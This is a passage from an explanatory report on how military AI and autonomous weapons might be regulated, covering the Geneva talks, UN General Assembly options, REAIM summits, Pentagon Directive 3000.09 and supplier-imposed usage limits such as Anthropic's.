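Diplomats discuss military AI in general separately from autonomous weapons. SIPRI (2025) warned that states may be missing an opportunity to align the two sets of talks. In June 2026, UN members met in Geneva for three days to exchange views on military AI, including targeting and decision-making tools. The United States, whose use of Maven is the best documented, did not attend, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026).

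Separate talks make some sense, because a ban on decision support would also cover software that warns of a school near the target. A rule on decision support would have to govern how people use it, for instance by requiring a second source of information before a strike. But the cases with the best evidence of harm to civilians, in Gaza and Minab, involved decision support, and the Geneva talks would not have produced a rule that covered either.

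### Other routes to a rule

The UN General Assembly decides by vote and includes states that have never joined the convention. It can also consider police use of autonomous weapons, which the Geneva talks largely leave aside. Its resolutions don't bind states, but it could open negotiations on a treaty. Willing states could also negotiate outside the UN, as happened with landmines and cluster munitions.

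Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, and that some observers and former military officials favour considering a process outside the present framework. The United States, Russia and Israel, which opposed binding rules, would presumably not join a treaty negotiated that way. South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, warned in September against moving the talks, because rival forums could deepen divisions. That caution was reasonable while a mandate in Geneva was still possible. After November, an outside treaty seems more likely to produce a binding ban on targeting people, though at first it would mainly bind states that don't make the most advanced weapons.

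The REAIM summits on responsible military AI bring together governments, companies and researchers, and cover decision support as well as weapons. Spain hosted the third summit in February 2026, and SIPRI reports that Blanchard presented the AutoPractices toolkit there. The summits can spread good practice, but their declarations are voluntary.

A state can also bind its own forces. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many of these weapons before development and again before deployment, which gives the policy more practical force than a summit declaration. But it doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons, and the department that wants them can waive the review or rewrite the policy.

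Suppliers can prohibit certain uses of their products. Anthropic did not want its models to run fully autonomous weapons. This was one of the restrictions at issue in the dispute that led the Pentagon to declare the company a supply-chain risk. A supplier's refusal can take effect faster than a treaty and can cover decision support too. But the Pentagon also has models from Anthropic's competitors, so one company's limit may only change which model the Pentagon uses.
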